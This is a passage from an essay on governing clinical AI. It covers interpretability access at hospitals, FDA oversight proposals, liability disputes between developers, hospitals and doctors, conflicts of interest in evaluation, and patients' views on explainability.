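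The proposal could greatly help interpretability research by removing several obstacles at once. An academic medical centre that builds its own model has the model's activations, the patients' records and the clinicians in one organisation. If a nurse reports that the model misfiled a message, a researcher there can look into it the same day. With a commercial product, the report might have to go through a contract manager and the supplier's help desk before it reached anyone who could examine the model.

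Support from three experts is not strong evidence that the plan would work. The centre would be checking its own work, and Califf doubts that any American health system can properly check a model once it is in use. Patients at a teaching hospital are often sicker than those at a rural clinic, so a model that is safe in one may not be safe in the other. Congress would need to decide when a model that spreads to other hospitals becomes a commercial product. It could also require centres to publish the faults they find, so that hospitals with fewer staff would benefit.

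A different proposal would centralise oversight. In an interview published by the University of Pennsylvania's Leonard Davis Institute, a contributor named Bergman calls for an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the US health department, funded by developers' fees (Penn LDI). The office would certify autonomous AI using benchmarks that specialist medical boards and other groups helped to set. Hospitals would not have to judge each product alone, but the office would not by itself give researchers access to a model's internals.

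### Who is liable?

In October 2026, groups representing hospitals and doctors lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argued that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. Providers had said much the same about AI devices in general a year earlier. According to MedTech Dive, the American Hospital Association wanted manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, with stricter duties for riskier products. One reason it gave was that many systems are a "black box", and hospitals that cannot see how a product works have more difficulty finding its flaws. The American College of Surgeons also thought vendors should do the monitoring.

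Device makers replied that existing rules already cover much of this. AdvaMed argued that manufacturers' quality systems provide "robust mechanisms" for validation and monitoring, and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association said that a "locked" model, which does not change by itself, may carry less risk and not need special monitoring. This last argument is only partly convincing, because a locked model can still perform worse when the mix of patients changes or when a hospital changes what goes into the prompt.

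Developers have a better argument when they point to the limits of their control. A manufacturer can improve an alert, but it can't ensure that a nurse is on duty to answer it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urges the FDA to consider the whole path from a model's output to a clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. Many manufacturers also don't control the foundation model their product uses, and the law firm Katten notes that the FDA has asked how their duties should apply in that case. The Consumer Technology Association says that there are few established protocols for who should monitor generative AI after hospitals start using it, and it prefers partnerships to "burdensome regulatory mandates".

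The FDA can tell a manufacturer to watch for errors, but if a patient is injured, an American court will usually decide who pays. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, expects the parties to blame one another and says they may already have shifted liability by contract (Medical Brief). He adds that patients may struggle to find out how a product works internally or to prove that it caused the harm. Interpretability research could help explain how the product works if a court could obtain the model.

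In the same month, the AMA proposed a framework that gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause can require a hospital to cover a vendor's legal costs even when the vendor's product was at fault. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from sharing responsibility, but its proposal leaves them with some of it. One speaker at an AMA panel said that doctors are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" and therefore need developers to disclose exactly what their tools can and cannot do (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*).

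Uncertainty about liability could also discourage people from looking for faults. Suppose researchers tell a supplier and a clinic that the message-sorting assistant misfiles messages about swelling when the patient plays it down. If a patient is later injured, a lawyer will ask why neither acted, so each might prefer not to know about the fault. Their contract could reduce this problem by giving each a duty it can carry out after such a report. For example, the supplier might have two weeks to reproduce the fault and tell its other customers, while the clinic sends all messages about new medicines to a nurse.

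Better reporting would help too. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA's reports of harm from devices to include risks specific to AI. Interpretability researchers could learn from these reports which failures happen in practice, so they would not have to rely on invented cases.

### How collaboration can go wrong

Some of the people best placed to judge a model also stand to gain from it. Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology it is studying with Goodfire, the Norwegian study included two of its own authors as informants, and OpenAI funded the first large study of AI Consult. These conflicts don't make the results false, but a team can reduce the risk of bias by having people with no stake in the product choose the test cases and judge the results. In the later Kenyan trial, for example, a panel of family physicians judged the red warnings. The errors such a panel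 finds can also be more useful to a company than a partner's praise.

Clinicians from one hospital may also mistake local habits for good medicine. IBM worked with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York to develop Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Hundreds of hospitals used it before IBM discontinued it in 2022. Hekler and Buettner write that its main problems included bias towards a single institution, training on synthetic cases and a poor fit with local practice elsewhere. The specialists were highly qualified, but a hospital in another country may have different drugs, budgets and patients.

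Consultation can also be a formality. The Federation of American Scientists wants to require clinician input in healthcare AI (*Making Healthcare AI Human-Centered through the Requirement of Clinician Input*), and funders can make a clinical partner a condition of a grant. These rules would get clinicians onto more teams, but a researcher could satisfy them by adding a busy cardiologist's name to an application and sending the finished paper for approval. A funder could guard against this by paying for the clinician's hours and asking the team to report what the clinician advised, what the team changed as a result, and what it ignored. The team that built the pneumothorax model, for example, could report that it changed the model after a clinician warned about chest drains.

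People other than doctors also know how care works. The AMA describes clinical experts as "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid and fits the standard of care, although it also wants patients to help shape policy (AMA). The American Hospital Association wrote its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) on behalf of hospitals and affiliated clinicians, including 2 million nurses, but nurses and their employers can want different things. A hospital might welcome a new alert that needs no extra staff, while the nurse who answers it has to phone doctors who do not know her, as the nurses at Duke did.

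Patients notice harms that professionals may not record. Andrea Downing, who leads a patients' rights group called the Light Collective, told the FDA that when an AI device makes a mistake, patients experience extra visits and tests, confusion about why their care has changed, and distress. Accuracy figures do not measure these harms. Dan Noyes, who has a chronic illness and works on healthcare AI, asked that patients be told when AI is used in their care and when developers update a model.

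Clinicians also can't safely guess how much patients care about explanations. In dermatology surveys cited by Hekler and Buettner, patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). But when members of UK citizens' juries had to choose between accuracy and explainability in a system for healthcare, between 86% and 92% chose accuracy. The answer evidently depends on how researchers ask and on what patients have to give up. For the message-sorting assistant, a team could ask patients whether they would accept an unnecessary phone call from a nurse if it meant the clinic missed fewer emergencies. Patients can answer that without knowing what a probe is, and the clinic could use their answer when it sets the cut-off.
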